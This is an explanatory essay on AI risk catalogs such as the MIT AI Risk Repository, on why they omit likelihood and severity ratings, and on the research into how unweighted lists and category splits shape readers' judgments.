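# AI risk catalogs without likelihood or severity: the criticism, the proposed ratings and the case for neutrality

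## What an AI risk catalog records and what it leaves out

An AI risk catalog is a published list, sorted into categories, of harms that artificial intelligence might cause or of things that might lead to such harms. Universities, companies and governments have produced dozens of them, most since 2020. One of the larger ones, the MIT AI Risk Repository, has more than 1,700 entries. It lists both "Bioterrorism" and "Controversial Opinions" without estimating how likely either harm is or how bad it would be. Critics object that such a list makes a catastrophe and a nuisance seem equally serious. Curators mostly reply that a catalog should describe the risks people have proposed and leave the ranking to others. Much of this disagreement stems from different understandings of what "risk" means and what a catalog entry is.

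### Risk as likelihood and severity

A standard definition in engineering comes from Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick, two risk analysts who worked on nuclear power plants. In *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) they broke the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? A full answer is a set of triplets,

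R = {⟨s₁, p₁, x₁⟩, ⟨s₂, p₂, x₂⟩, …, ⟨sₙ, pₙ, xₙ⟩},

in which each s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage it does. For a chemical plant one triplet might read: a storage tank ruptures; once in 500 years; three deaths. Cross out the last two terms in every triplet and a list of scenarios remains. It may be an excellent list, but nobody could tell from it whether the plant is safe.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, uses the same two quantities. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Likelihood is the probability that a defined harm occurs within a stated period and under stated conditions. A percentage means very little without that period and those conditions. Severity is how bad the harm is if it occurs, measured in a unit such as deaths or on a scale from negligible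 to catastrophic. Expected harm is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its severity.

An AI risk catalog lists what could go wrong but leaves out how likely and how severe each risk is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reviews unsolved problems in managing the risks of the most advanced AI systems at each stage of the process: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. A catalog is useful for identification, since a team that reads through it may notice a danger it had overlooked. Estimating the likelihood and severity of that danger belongs to analysis, and judging whether the resulting risk is acceptable belongs to evaluation.

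People sometimes call these catalogs risk registers, but a risk register is a working list that an organization or government keeps for itself, and it normally has the likelihood and severity columns that a catalog lacks. RecordPoint's *Risk Register*, a help page from a vendor of data-governance software, shows a typical layout: a description of the risk, its likelihood, its impact, the people it affects, the state of mitigation, who is responsible, and how much risk remains afterwards. The page doesn't show how well users fill in these fields. Users can also link each risk to particular AI systems. A catalog entry such as "the model leaks customer data" doesn't refer to any particular chatbot, but a bank that enters the same risk in its register can ask how often its own chatbot, with its access to the bank's records, is likely to leak data in the coming year.

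### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The research group MIT FutureTech created the Repository with researchers from the University of Queensland and several other organizations. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the current edition, which collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, taxonomies and similar documents. The researchers' searches and consultations produced 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these, using a machine-learning tool to help decide when to stop, then read 91 in full and kept 43. They added another 31 documents from recommendations received between May 2024 and December 2025. Of the 74 documents, 25 are peer-reviewed articles, and the others are preprints, conference papers and reports.

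They included documents that classify risks but had a rule excluding those about how to assess them. One would expect to find most of the discussion of likelihood and severity, which the list lacks, in the excluded documents.

An entry is one category or subcategory from one of these documents, with its description, in the original authors' words as far as possible. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the project's public page, sets out what goes with it: the title and authors of the source, a supporting quotation with its page number, and codes from two classification schemes. The first scheme, the Causal Taxonomy, has three codes:

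- entity: whether a human or an AI system causes the harm by a decision or action
- intent: whether the harm is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal
- timing: whether it arises before or after the system's deployment

Each has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. The second scheme, the Domain Taxonomy, has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. The domains contain 24 subdomains, such as "Environmental harm" or "Multi-agent risks".

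Here are three entries as they appear on PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes records with the Repository's codes. Its index, *AI Risks*, lists 1,686 records, somewhat fewer than the Repository's current edition.

| Entry | Subdomain | Timing | Likelihood or severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioterrorism | 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | Post-deployment | None |
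| Harmful Content - Toxicity | 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | Post-deployment | None |
| Controversial Opinions | 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | Post-deployment | None |

(The project's website swaps two of the numbers: there the weapons subdomain is 4.3 and fraud is 4.2.)

PromptRiskDB's *Bioterrorism* entry is a single sentence saying that AIs with knowledge of bioengineering could help people create novel bioweapons and make such agents easier to obtain. The coders gave it "AI" for entity and "intentional" for intent, although the intention would presumably be a terrorist's, because they coded the wording and tried not to interpret it. PromptRiskDB's toxicity entry covers help with crime, self-harm and identity theft, as well as bad advice on health or money, and is coded "human" and "intentional". It has the same subdomain and timing codes as "Controversial Opinions", so filtering the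 database on those two codes returns both entries, and the codes don't show that one of them might involve a death.

Readers also can't work out how likely or severe a risk is by counting entries. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a preprint updated in 2025, broke down an earlier edition of the catalog, with 1,612 risks from 65 documents, by subdomain. Exposure to toxic content accounted for 8% of the entries, and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm for 5%. But 57% of the documents mentioned the weapons subdomain at least once, against 33% for toxic content. Documents that cover toxic content evidently divide it into more separate risks. The number of entries under a heading therefore reflects how finely the sources divide the subject, and is a very poor guide to how much harm to expect.

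The sources also differ in how much evidence they provide about how often the harms they describe occur. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists among its new documents a taxonomy of generative AI failures based on 499 publicly reported incidents and a framework for modeling the pathways to catastrophic risks. The framework deals largely with events that have not happened, but entries from both documents take the same form in the database.

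### What the compilers concede

In the preprint, Slattery and colleagues write that the database "does not convey the impact or likelihood of risks". In the 2026 edition, they write that they traded some precision for comprehensiveness and "could not capture risk likelihood, severity, or interactions between risks". Of the risks they coded, 62% arise after deployment and only 13% before it, which might mean that the field neglects what can go wrong during development. They note that judging whether it does would require evidence about frequency and severity, which was beyond the scope of their review.

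The omission was deliberate. While designing the Causal Taxonomy, the team showed a draft to four experts and potential users, one of whom suggested capturing severity and probability in later coding because both matter so much to policy. The team left this for future work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the wider project to which the Repository belongs, now publishes guidance that directs AI assistants to the Repository for questions about which risks exist, and to a separate page with the results of its 2026 expert survey for questions about which risks matter most.

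Slattery and colleagues follow the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional association, in defining an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" associated with developing or deploying AI. The Repository's entries count as risks under this definition, which doesn't require likelihood or severity ratings. Under Kaplan and Garrick's definition, or the AI Act's, they are only scenarios until someone adds those ratings. The source documents don't help much in choosing between the definitions because most of them, according to the preprint, never explicitly define "risk".

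Other catalogs have the same gap, including at least one that defines risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) defines it much as the EU does, as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The profile then lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, in alphabetical order from information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to supply chain problems, but rates none of them. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) lists 13 categories of large-scale risk and 50 sources that contribute to them, also without ratings. Unlike most catalogs, it separates the risks from their sources.

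### Causes, events, harms and conditions

The MIT database mixes "instrumental" risks, such as a poorly trained system, with "terminal" ones, in which AI causes harm, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. The entries vary more than these two categories suggest, and whether anyone can rate an entry depends on what it describes.

Events are the easiest catalog entries to assign a likelihood. "Bioterrorism" is nearly an event, although the entry describes a capability that would make an attack easier rather than the attack itself. A forecaster could estimate the probability that an attack with an AI-designed pathogen kills at least a hundred people before the end of 2030. That may be very hard to estimate, but in 2031 people will be able to check whether it happened.

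For a harm that is already happening, a useful estimate would have to measure how many people it affects and how badly. One entry on PromptRiskDB, for example, covers discrimination, hate speech and exclusion, including the unfair treatment that results when a language model works better for some social groups than for others. The entry describes these problems as widely observed and documented, so the probability that they occur somewhere is 1, and stating it would add no information.

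Entries that describe causes are harder to rate. PromptRiskDB's *Risks from data (Risks of improper content and poisoning in training data)* concerns training data that contains false or illegal material, or that an attacker has tampered with. Some large training set almost certainly contains false statements. But nobody can rate the severity of a false statement without specifying its consequence, which might be a wrong date in a school essay or a wrong dose in a hospital.

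Other entries describe ongoing conditions rather than events. *Risk category* prints one of these, "Cooperation: Commitment", in full, again as a category, subcategory and description. It concerns AI assistants that get their way because they can commit to a course of action faster than other people's assistants can. According to the entry, the adverse impact "may be small" if two friends are using their assistants to agree on a restaurant, but it may be serious if two elected representatives are dividing public money between education and social care. Because the entry covers both cases, as well as the possibility that such commitments help people cooperate, no single severity rating fits it.

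A few entries are not risks. The PromptRiskDB entry *AI* is a dimension of a framework (either a human or an AI system may trigger a risk), and the coders marked it as excluded. In the 2026 edition, the team discarded 87 entries from the causal coding because they did not fit its definition of a risk, and found too little information in another 136. The total of 1,725 still includes all of these entries.

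Sorting the entries into 24 subdomains leaves the same problem, because the subdomains are just as mixed. "Competitive dynamics" is a condition that causes harm by making other entries more likely, because developers in a race are more likely to release unsafe systems. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm that may come from malicious people, misaligned systems or malfunction, each of which has its own subdomain. Anyone who added up the expected deaths in every subdomain would count some deaths two or three times.

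A rater can often fill in details that an entry lacks, such as which system is involved, whom it harms and by when. The sources omit many such details, and 27 of the 74 documents never explicitly define the type of AI they discuss. But the resulting rating applies to the rater's own scenario, so two raters who fill the gaps differently can give different ratings even if they agree on all the relevant facts.

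## Does an unweighted list make unequal harms look equal?

Critics worry that someone who opens an AI risk catalog to decide what to work on, or what to pay for, will fall back on its layout: every entry takes up one row, so the entries seem to matter about equally. Flattening is a convenient name for this alleged effect. The argument that it does damage has four steps:

1. AI risks differ in expected harm by orders of magnitude.
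2. In an unweighted list, every risk gets the same space.
3. Readers let that format guide where their attention or money goes.
4. So the largest risks get too little of both.

Parts of this argument are easier to find in print than the whole, mainly in the limitations that the curators concede and in news reports that repeat them. BigDATAwire's *MIT Releases a Comprehensive Repository of AI Risks* (2024), for example, notes in one sentence that the Repository doesn't sort risks by factors such as likelihood. Some of the sharpest criticism comes from the Repository's own compilers, several of whom also wrote *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report on the MIT team's expert survey. In it, Saeri, Graham and colleagues come closer to a complaint, writing that there have been few attempts to rank AI risks systematically, although organizations have limited resources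 and must choose among risks.

### How far apart the risks are

Two entries in the same list can differ enormously in expected harm. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%. With about 8 billion people alive, that comes to 240 million expected deaths. If the forecast were ten thousand times too high, the figure would still be 24,000. It's hard to interpret the entry "Controversial Opinions" in a way that implies harm on either scale.

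The Repository's 24 subdomains seem much closer together. In the MIT survey, 272 experts estimated the probability of harms of different sizes over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities at 21.5% if organizations add no new safeguards. With practical safeguards, they still put the chance of catastrophe above 5% for every subdomain. These figures come from different scenarios, but they differ only by a factor of about four.

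Part of the explanation may be that the scale's "catastrophic" level has no upper limit, so a million deaths and a billion deaths get the same rating. Each subdomain also combines large and small harms, which reduces the differences between subdomains. The claim that AI risks differ by orders of magnitude is therefore well supported for individual entries but unsettled for subdomains. Readers who use only the 24 subdomain headings, rather than the 1,725 entries, may be misled less by an unweighted list than the critics suppose.

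### Four made-up risks

Suppose a catalog lists four very unequal harms, each a single event that might happen in the next ten years.

| Risk | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Share of the list | Share of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 25% | 0.2% |
| B | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 25% | 0.9% |
| C | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 25% | 9.0% |
| D | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 25% | 89.9% |

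Someone with the unweighted version sees only the names. If she divides a $100 million budget evenly, D gets $25 million. According to Saeri and colleagues, ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, advises allocating effort in proportion to expected harm. Under that rule, D would get about $90 million and A about $160,000.

Defenders of the unweighted list can answer that nobody knows D's probability so exactly. (Whether anyone can estimate such probabilities at all is a separate dispute.) Perhaps the most anyone can say is that it lies between 0.000001 and 0.01. D's expected deaths then range from 1 to 10,000, and its share of the total from about 1% to about 99%. If the catalog printed "90%" beside D, readers wouldn't see how wide that range is, and some would mistake a guess for a measurement.

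This is a good argument against printing a single weight, but it doesn't justify an even split. Whatever D's probability is, A accounts for at most 1.6% of the expected deaths. D accounts for a quarter of them only if its probability is about 1 in 27,000.

A wide range doesn't stop anyone from calculating an expectation, either. Suppose a reader thinks the true probability is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step between 0.000001 and 0.01, and spreads her belief evenly on a logarithmic scale. Expected deaths depend on the mean of that distribution, which is

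(0.01 − 0.000001) / ln(10,000) ≈ 0.0011.

That puts D at 91% of the expected deaths, almost the same share as the single figure gave. But the midpoint of the same distribution is 0.0001, and using it would put D at 47%. Two people with identical uncertainty could therefore print very different weights. About nine tenths of the mean comes from the top step, between 0.001 and 0.01, so D's share depends heavily on whether values that high are credible. Printing a range beside D would convey this uncertainty more honestly than either percentage.

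Expected deaths alone don't determine how a budget should be spent. If no known measure would make D less likely, and a $10,000 repair would prevent A, then the repair is money well spent. To show that large risks get too little money or attention, a critic also has to show that more would reduce them, and that premise is missing from the four steps above.

### How categories shape judgment

Psychologists have a fair amount of evidence from outside AI on whether readers let a format guide them. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied the branching diagrams that engineers use to sort the ways a machine can fail. Their diagrams showed why a car might not start, and had between four and eight branches, such as the battery, the ignition and the fuel system.

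In one comparison, experienced mechanics looked at a tree diagram of possible causes with seven branches, one of them labeled "all other problems". They imagined 100 cases of a car that won't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches. The missing causes could still stop a car, so the second group's figure for "all other problems" should have been higher by the number of cases the first group had put under those three branches. It was higher, but by less than that.

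Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a cause to be more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. Adding detail without splitting branches made only a small difference.

These results give a good reason to compile a long catalog of AI risks, because people underestimate causes that nobody has listed for them. But people also give more weight to a cause that appears under two headings, and in a catalog that draws on 74 documents, many causes appear under several.

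Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, studied the general tendency, which they call partition dependence. The probability that people assign to an event changes with the categories on offer. They suggest that people start from an "ignorance prior", which gives each of K categories a probability of 1/K, and then adjust too little toward what they believe. For example, when asked whether Sunday will be the hottest day of next week, a person who thinks of two cases, yes and no, starts at 1/2, while a person who thinks of seven days starts at 1/7.

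One simple way to write the idea is

stated share = λ × (1/K) + (1 − λ) × believed share,

where λ is 0 if the format has no effect and 1 if nothing else counts. Take λ = ½, a value chosen only for illustration, and a reader who knows the correct shares for the four invented risks. She would give D about 57% instead of 90%, and A about 13% instead of 0.2%. Now let the compiler divide A into three entries, one for each of three places where it might happen. K rises from four to six, and A's three entries together get 25%. The danger from A is the same as before.

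Fox and Clemen ran five studies. The first two showed partition dependence for separate events and for quantities on a continuous scale. The next two found that it weakened as people knew more about the subject. The last found it among top experts in decision analysis, who presumably know about such biases. The effect also seems to replicate reasonably well. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a preregistered replication of related 2003 experiments by Fox and Rottenstreich, mostly succeeded, but the effects were weaker, and one question and one entire study gave no consistent support.

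Asking for ranges instead of single figures doesn't solve the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people without special training gave a lower and an upper probability, and their bounds still shifted with the categories. Risk ratings may have the same problem. The experts in the MIT survey spread their probabilities over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and someone with no idea would give each level 20%. If the experts started near 20% and adjusted too little, they would have overstated the chance of catastrophe wherever they believed it to be small. This may be part of why no subdomain came out below 5%, although the survey figures alone can't confirm it.

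The probability experiments are a slightly awkward comparison for a catalog, because their probabilities had to add up to 100%, whereas catalog risks such as bioterrorism and mass unemployment can both happen. Attention and money do have a fixed total, so the evidence about how people divide those is more relevant to the critics' argument.

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the objectives in a decision, as someone choosing a job might weigh pay against location. There were always three objectives, divided into a total of three, four, five or six attributes, and people gave significantly more weight to the objectives that were divided into more parts. This happened with several methods of asking, though the effect was somewhat weaker when the weights were inferred from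 overall judgments. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that when people divided money among beneficiaries, the amounts similarly depended on how the beneficiaries were grouped. Relevant experience weakened this effect in one of their studies, and strong preferences weakened it in another.

The Repository groups 24 subdomains into seven domains, so the weight a reader gives each risk could depend heavily on where they start. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, assume that people begin with equal weights and adjust from there, and they offer a way to correct the resulting bias. Someone who began by dividing a budget equally among the seven domains, and then equally within each, would give 7.1% to "Overreliance and unsafe use", one of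 two subdomains in its domain, and 2.4% to "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", one of six in its domain. Dividing the budget equally among all 24 subdomains would give each 4.2%.

None of these experiments used an AI risk catalog, and the differences could matter. The fault trees had at most eight branches, and Weber and colleagues used at most six attributes. People search or filter a catalog of 1,725 rows, or read its headings, rather than starting with an equal share of attention for each row, so any effect would presumably come from the domains and subdomains. Participants in an experiment are also done once they have given their numbers, whereas a safety team can argue for weeks before it spends anything.

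A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give two groups of policy staff the same risks, with the mass-casualty entries under one heading for the first group and under four for the second, and ask everyone to divide $100 million. If the two groups divided it similarly, there would be little reason to worry that an unweighted list makes unequal harms look equal. A third group could see ratings beside the entries, to test whether ratings help. Existing experiments support the worry only by analogy, which is quite good for people who divide a budget by category but poor for people who look up one risk at a time.

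### Counts mistaken for importance

Each entry in the catalog gets the same space, but some subjects have a hundred entries and others have a dozen. People who summarize the catalog tend to count the entries in each subject.

Competitive dynamics, the subdomain for AI races, shows that a subdomain can have few entries and still be rated severe. It made up 1% of the entries in the edition with 1,612 risks, compared with 9% for systems that lack capability or robustness. The experts in the MIT survey gave it a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest of any subdomain. A funder who allocated research grants in proportion to entries would spend roughly nine times as much on robustness as on competitive dynamics.

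Counting documents instead of entries gives a different result. Competitive dynamics makes up 1% of the entries in that edition, but about 21% of the documents mention it. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with each other, have about three times as many entries as competitive dynamics, but only 5% of the documents mention them. That is three documents, one of which covers none of the other subdomains. Slattery and colleagues suggest combining the taxonomy with something like expert ratings to set priorities, and neither count can replace those ratings.

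Journalists have used the counts as weights. Boing Boing's *MIT's AI risk database exposes 700+ ways AI could ruin your life* (2024) quotes a summary from MIT Technology Review in which the "most common risks" concern system safety and robustness (76%), unfair bias (63%) and privacy (61%). These figures are the percentages of source documents that mention each subject, and they don't measure how often a system fails or discriminates. According to the same summary, people spotted just 10% of the risks before deployment, but 10% is the share of entries that describe a risk as arising before deployment, regardless of when anyone noticed it. The title of ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* has the same problem, since the database contains no information about which risks are big.

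The curators, too, sometimes treat counts of entries as facts about the risks themselves. Peter Slattery, who leads the project, said in an interview for *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2024) that "most of the risks (51%) were caused by AI systems". By March 2025, about seven months later, the team had added 22 documents and the share of entries with AI as the cause had fallen to 41%. The share presumably fell because the new documents described risks differently, not because AI systems' behavior had improved.

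Readers can also take a low count as a sign that a subject has been neglected. Slattery and colleagues call some of the rarely listed subdomains "underexplored", including competitive dynamics and the welfare of AI systems. If the expert panel is right, the label fits competitive dynamics. But a subject may have few entries because researchers looked into it and found little to worry about.

Neil Thompson, who heads the MIT group, told BigDATAwire that the team wanted to notice when everyone focuses on one type of risk and overlooks others "of similar importance". To do that, the team needs to measure both attention and importance. Counts of entries and documents roughly measure attention among people who write taxonomies, but the team would need another source to measure importance.

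### Objections to the argument

Curators can fairly say that listing risks together doesn't imply they are equal, just as a telephone directory doesn't imply that all its subscribers are equally worth calling. A risk's inclusion in a catalog means only that somebody has proposed it. But the flattening argument is about how readers respond to a list, and they can be misled even if the list implies nothing about equality. The mechanics, for example, assigned too few cases to the branch for all other problems even though they could see it.

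How much a warning would help depends on why this happens. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations: that the missing causes don't come to mind, that people are unsure what each branch covers, and that they trust the tree to include whatever matters. If misplaced trust were the only cause, curators could fix it by stating clearly that the entries aren't equal. But Fox and Clemen argue that partition dependence isn't fully explained by what comes to mind, how people interpret the categories and what they think the experimenter wants. Someone who starts from equal shares and adjusts too little might still do so after reading the warning.

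Another objection is that expert readers supply their own weights. An epidemiologist doesn't need a severity column to know that a pandemic is worse than a rude chatbot, and the finding that knowledge weakens partition dependence supports this. The objection is much weaker for a catalog that runs from hate speech to the energy use of data centers, because hardly anyone is an expert on all of it. The epidemiologist may not know how to weigh overreliance on chatbots against power centralization.

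Other readers already weigh risks inaccurately. In one study from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, how often 41 causes of death occur. People overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones, and they exaggerated some specific causes beyond that pattern. This is a kind of flattening that occurs without a catalog, so an unweighted list can't be the cause of it. But such a list also gives readers nothing to correct it with, whereas even rough frequencies might help.

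Replacing a list with a ranking can hide common harms instead of rare ones. Ranking the four invented risks by expected deaths puts A last, although it is the only one that will probably happen. If a government published only the top two, the people who could prevent A might never hear of it. Ranking by deaths also puts every nonfatal harm at the bottom, such as losing a job offer because of a biased hiring system.

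Readers on Boing Boing's forum had a similar argument. One commenter complained that people who worry about AI catastrophe were neglecting the more likely result, misery for many people who aren't white or well off. Another replied that extinction is plainly the worse outcome if it happens. The first answered that likelihood was the point and cited the MIT study as support, although the study doesn't estimate likelihood. If the list had rated both likelihood and severity, each commenter could have sorted it by the rating they cared about, and they could have seen how much of their disagreement was about facts.

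## Why curators decline to rank risks

Compilers of AI risk catalogs mostly explain the missing ratings in a sentence or two, often in a passage on limitations. A sympathetic reader therefore has to supply some of the reasons for leaving risks unranked.

### Describing without endorsing

Slattery and colleagues present the Repository as a "catalog of risks from AI, rather than an argument" about which ones matter more. Uuk and colleagues call their paper, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), "purely descriptive". They record how academics characterize large-scale risks from AI without judging whether any of those risks is plausible. On this view, a compiler reports claims without vouching for them. Risto Uuk co-wrote both papers, so the similarity in approach is unsurprising.

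Slattery and colleagues add that including a risk isn't an "endorsement of a risk's framing or significance". One practical reason is that some authors they drew on hold developers responsible for biased systems but wrote phrases like "the model generates". The coders followed the wording and recorded AI as the cause. Anyone who cites those codes as MIT's opinion about who causes discrimination may attribute to MIT a view that neither it nor the original authors hold.

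But a compiler can describe severity too. Some authors say how bad or how likely they think a risk is, and the database could record this in a column, with page numbers, without anyone at MIT endorsing it. Many entries in the column would be blank, partly because the team excluded documents about assessing risk. It added that exclusion after registering its protocol, to keep only the most relevant documents. The wish to describe explains why the team didn't rate the risks itself, but not why it left out other people's ratings.

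The compilers also sometimes go beyond describing risks to judging their importance. Slattery and colleagues write that several areas seem underexplored relative to "their importance", which presupposes some view of how important they are. In his 2024 interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Slattery said he was surprised that so few frameworks mentioned competitive dynamics or the loss of a shared reality, which suggests he didn't consider either topic minor. Both judgments may well be right, but readers can't check them against anything in the catalog.

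### Too little evidence

NIST comes closest to citing weak evidence as a reason for not rating risks. Its generative AI profile, *NIST AI 600-1*, calls the science of measuring AI safety "immature" and warns that many risks are hard to scope because of uncertainty about what the systems can do. One can infer that this is why the profile doesn't rate its twelve risks, although saying that estimates are difficult isn't quite the same as giving a reason not to publish any.

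Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, help to explain why the evidence is thin. They drew on a public collection of more than 1,500 incidents and issues but still found it hard to separate a technology's direct effects from its indirect ones. They also point out that where no law requires reporting, companies have little incentive to admit to problems that might bring lawsuits or bad publicity. Some of the evidence is missing because people withhold it, so waiting won't necessarily produce it. Ratings based on reported incidents would also understate the harms that are easiest to hide, which supports the curators' reluctance to rate risks.

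This reason is weaker for some risks than for others, because the evidence isn't equally thin everywhere. Saeri and colleagues note that cybercrime has a track record that can partly anchor an estimate, whereas power centralization and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with people's) don't. That would justify leaving some ratings blank or giving very wide ranges, but not leaving all of them blank. People who have to act also can't wait for better evidence. A company that releases a model next month has to decide how to spend its safety budget, and if specialists don't offer a rough estimate, its own staff will have to make one, probably with less knowledge.

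### Different places and different dates

Uuk and colleagues give the most explicit reason for not ranking. They list their 13 risk categories alphabetically rather than by severity or likelihood because the categories' relative importance "may vary across contexts and time".

The part about context is easy to accept: an error that spoils a school essay might kill a patient in a hospital.

Saeri and colleagues also observe that a failure can be "negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another", but they treat this as a reason to collect more ratings. Rating by context is evidently possible, though laborious. In the MIT survey, experts judged how vulnerable each of 14 sectors is to each of the 24 subdomains, 336 combinations in all.

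The results also varied less than the argument from context might suggest. Information, finance and national security were the most vulnerable sectors across most of the risks. The survey's web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that many sectors face overlapping risks rather than separate ones. This doesn't settle the matter, because a sector is still a very broad context. Health care, for example, includes both appointment reminders and intensive care.

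Differences in context are a good reason not to publish one rating for every user, but a weaker reason not to publish one for a stated user. A national government, for example, is responsible for both schools and hospitals and may want to know the total harm across them.

The part about time suggests another argument, that ratings go out of date faster than categories do. None of these compilers makes the comparison outright, but Saeri and colleagues caution that their experts were judging "a snapshot in time in a rapidly changing environment", and the Repository's history fits the idea fairly well. In August 2024 it had 777 risks from 43 documents, sorted into seven domains and 23 subdomains. By the end of 2025 it had more than twice as many risks, from 74 documents, but still seven domains and only one more subdomain. The survey's ratings cover the five years from September 2025, and about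 nine months of that period had passed when Saeri and colleagues published them in June 2026.

But categories go stale too. Abercrombie and colleagues complain that earlier taxonomies of AI harms "become quickly out-of-date", and they cite a UN advisory board that called a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time a "fool's errand". Compilers deal with this by dating and revising their catalogs, and they could do the same with ratings. The MIT team already reviews newly proposed documents twice a year. It is unclear how often it would need to redo the ratings, because a single survey can't show how quickly experts change their minds. Saeri and colleagues suggest tracking expert judgments over time. If those judgments barely changed in a year or two, stale ratings would mostly cease to be a concern.

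### Readers who disagree

Slattery and colleagues write that the Repository "cannot, and will not, resolve" disagreements about how to prioritize risks. They hope it will reduce "illusory disagreements" instead. Two people may argue about "privacy", for instance, when one means a model that leaks its training data and the other means government surveillance. A shared list with clear descriptions can help them notice this, however important they think either risk is.

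In 2024, Slattery described the intended audience as policymakers, researchers, people in industry and AI safety experts. These groups could probably agree on a list of risks but would almost certainly disagree about how to rank them. A published ranking would plausibly have driven some of them away. That may be why the team didn't publish one, but it hasn't given this as a reason.

Some of the disagreement is about values. One person may think the collapse of a democracy is worse than a hundred thousand deaths, another may not, and data about AI won't settle it. They may also disagree about whose harm counts. None of the ten areas of harm in the MIT survey covered harm to AI systems themselves, so the experts had difficulty rating the subdomain "AI welfare and rights". Saeri and colleagues warn that its low ratings don't mean the experts consider it unimportant. The team could list this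 risk after finding an author who had proposed it, but needed some way to count harm to an AI system in order to rate it.

This is probably the best reason for not publishing a single overall ranking. It's a much weaker reason for publishing no estimates at all, because people with different values can often use the same facts. A catalog with separate columns for likelihood, deaths, financial loss and number of people affected would let readers decide how much weight to give each. Choosing the columns also involves values, as the problem with AI welfare shows, but a reader who dislikes the choice can ignore or add a column more easily than she can undo the weighting in a ranking.

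### The list first, ratings later

When the Repository launched, Neil Thompson told ITPro, "We are starting with a comprehensive checklist". The checklist comes first because raters need to agree on what each risk includes before they rate it. In the 2026 edition, Slattery and colleagues write that the field would benefit from assessing how severe and how likely the listed risks are. By then, the survey had already collected its ratings.

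This reason is the easiest to believe, since the team acted on it. The delay still left many users with a list without ratings. The survey's results came out 22 months after the Repository, and according to Slattery, more than 35,000 people had used the website in less than a week after the launch.

Trying to rate a list can also reveal problems with it, such as the overlap between the subdomains for weapons and for dangerous capabilities. If a dozen people had tried to rate a draft in 2024, they might have noticed the overlap while the team could still move the boundary without disrupting anyone's work.

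If the arguments from context and time made ratings worthless in 2024, they would have done so in 2025 as well. Because the team decided to collect ratings anyway, it seems to regard those arguments as reasons to rate carefully and date the results.

### Can a list be neutral?

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalog of what can go wrong with general-purpose AI and what can be done about it, describes itself as "neutral with respect to any existing regulatory framework". This kind of neutrality, between bodies of law, lets people who write standards use the text in any country. It isn't a reason to leave out ratings, because a toxin is equally deadly under any country's regulations.

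Uuk and colleagues say they are neutral on the merit of individual claims, which is closer to what critics of unweighted lists have in mind. But compilers have to decide where to look for claims and which to keep before they can be neutral about them.

| Catalog | What the compilers include | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | English-language classifications that cover several kinds of AI risk | Classifications for one sector or one kind of risk; methods of assessing risk |
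| Uuk and colleagues | Large-scale risks in the academic literature | Smaller harms; blogs, newspapers and podcasts |
| NIST | Risks of generative AI with empirical support | Speculative future risks |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Near-term risks and documented harms | Long-term risks |

The example of loss of control shows how much these inclusion rules matter. Uuk and colleagues' alphabetical list begins with "Control", the risk that AI systems act against human interests. Someone who reads only catalogs of documented harms will see much less of this risk, and may not see the extreme version at all. Neither set of compilers has rated anything, but their readers will get quite different ideas of which risks to worry about. Some of the rules are themselves rough ratings, because a compiler who includes only large-scale risks has to judge which risks are large, and one who leaves out speculative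 risks has to judge how good the evidence is.

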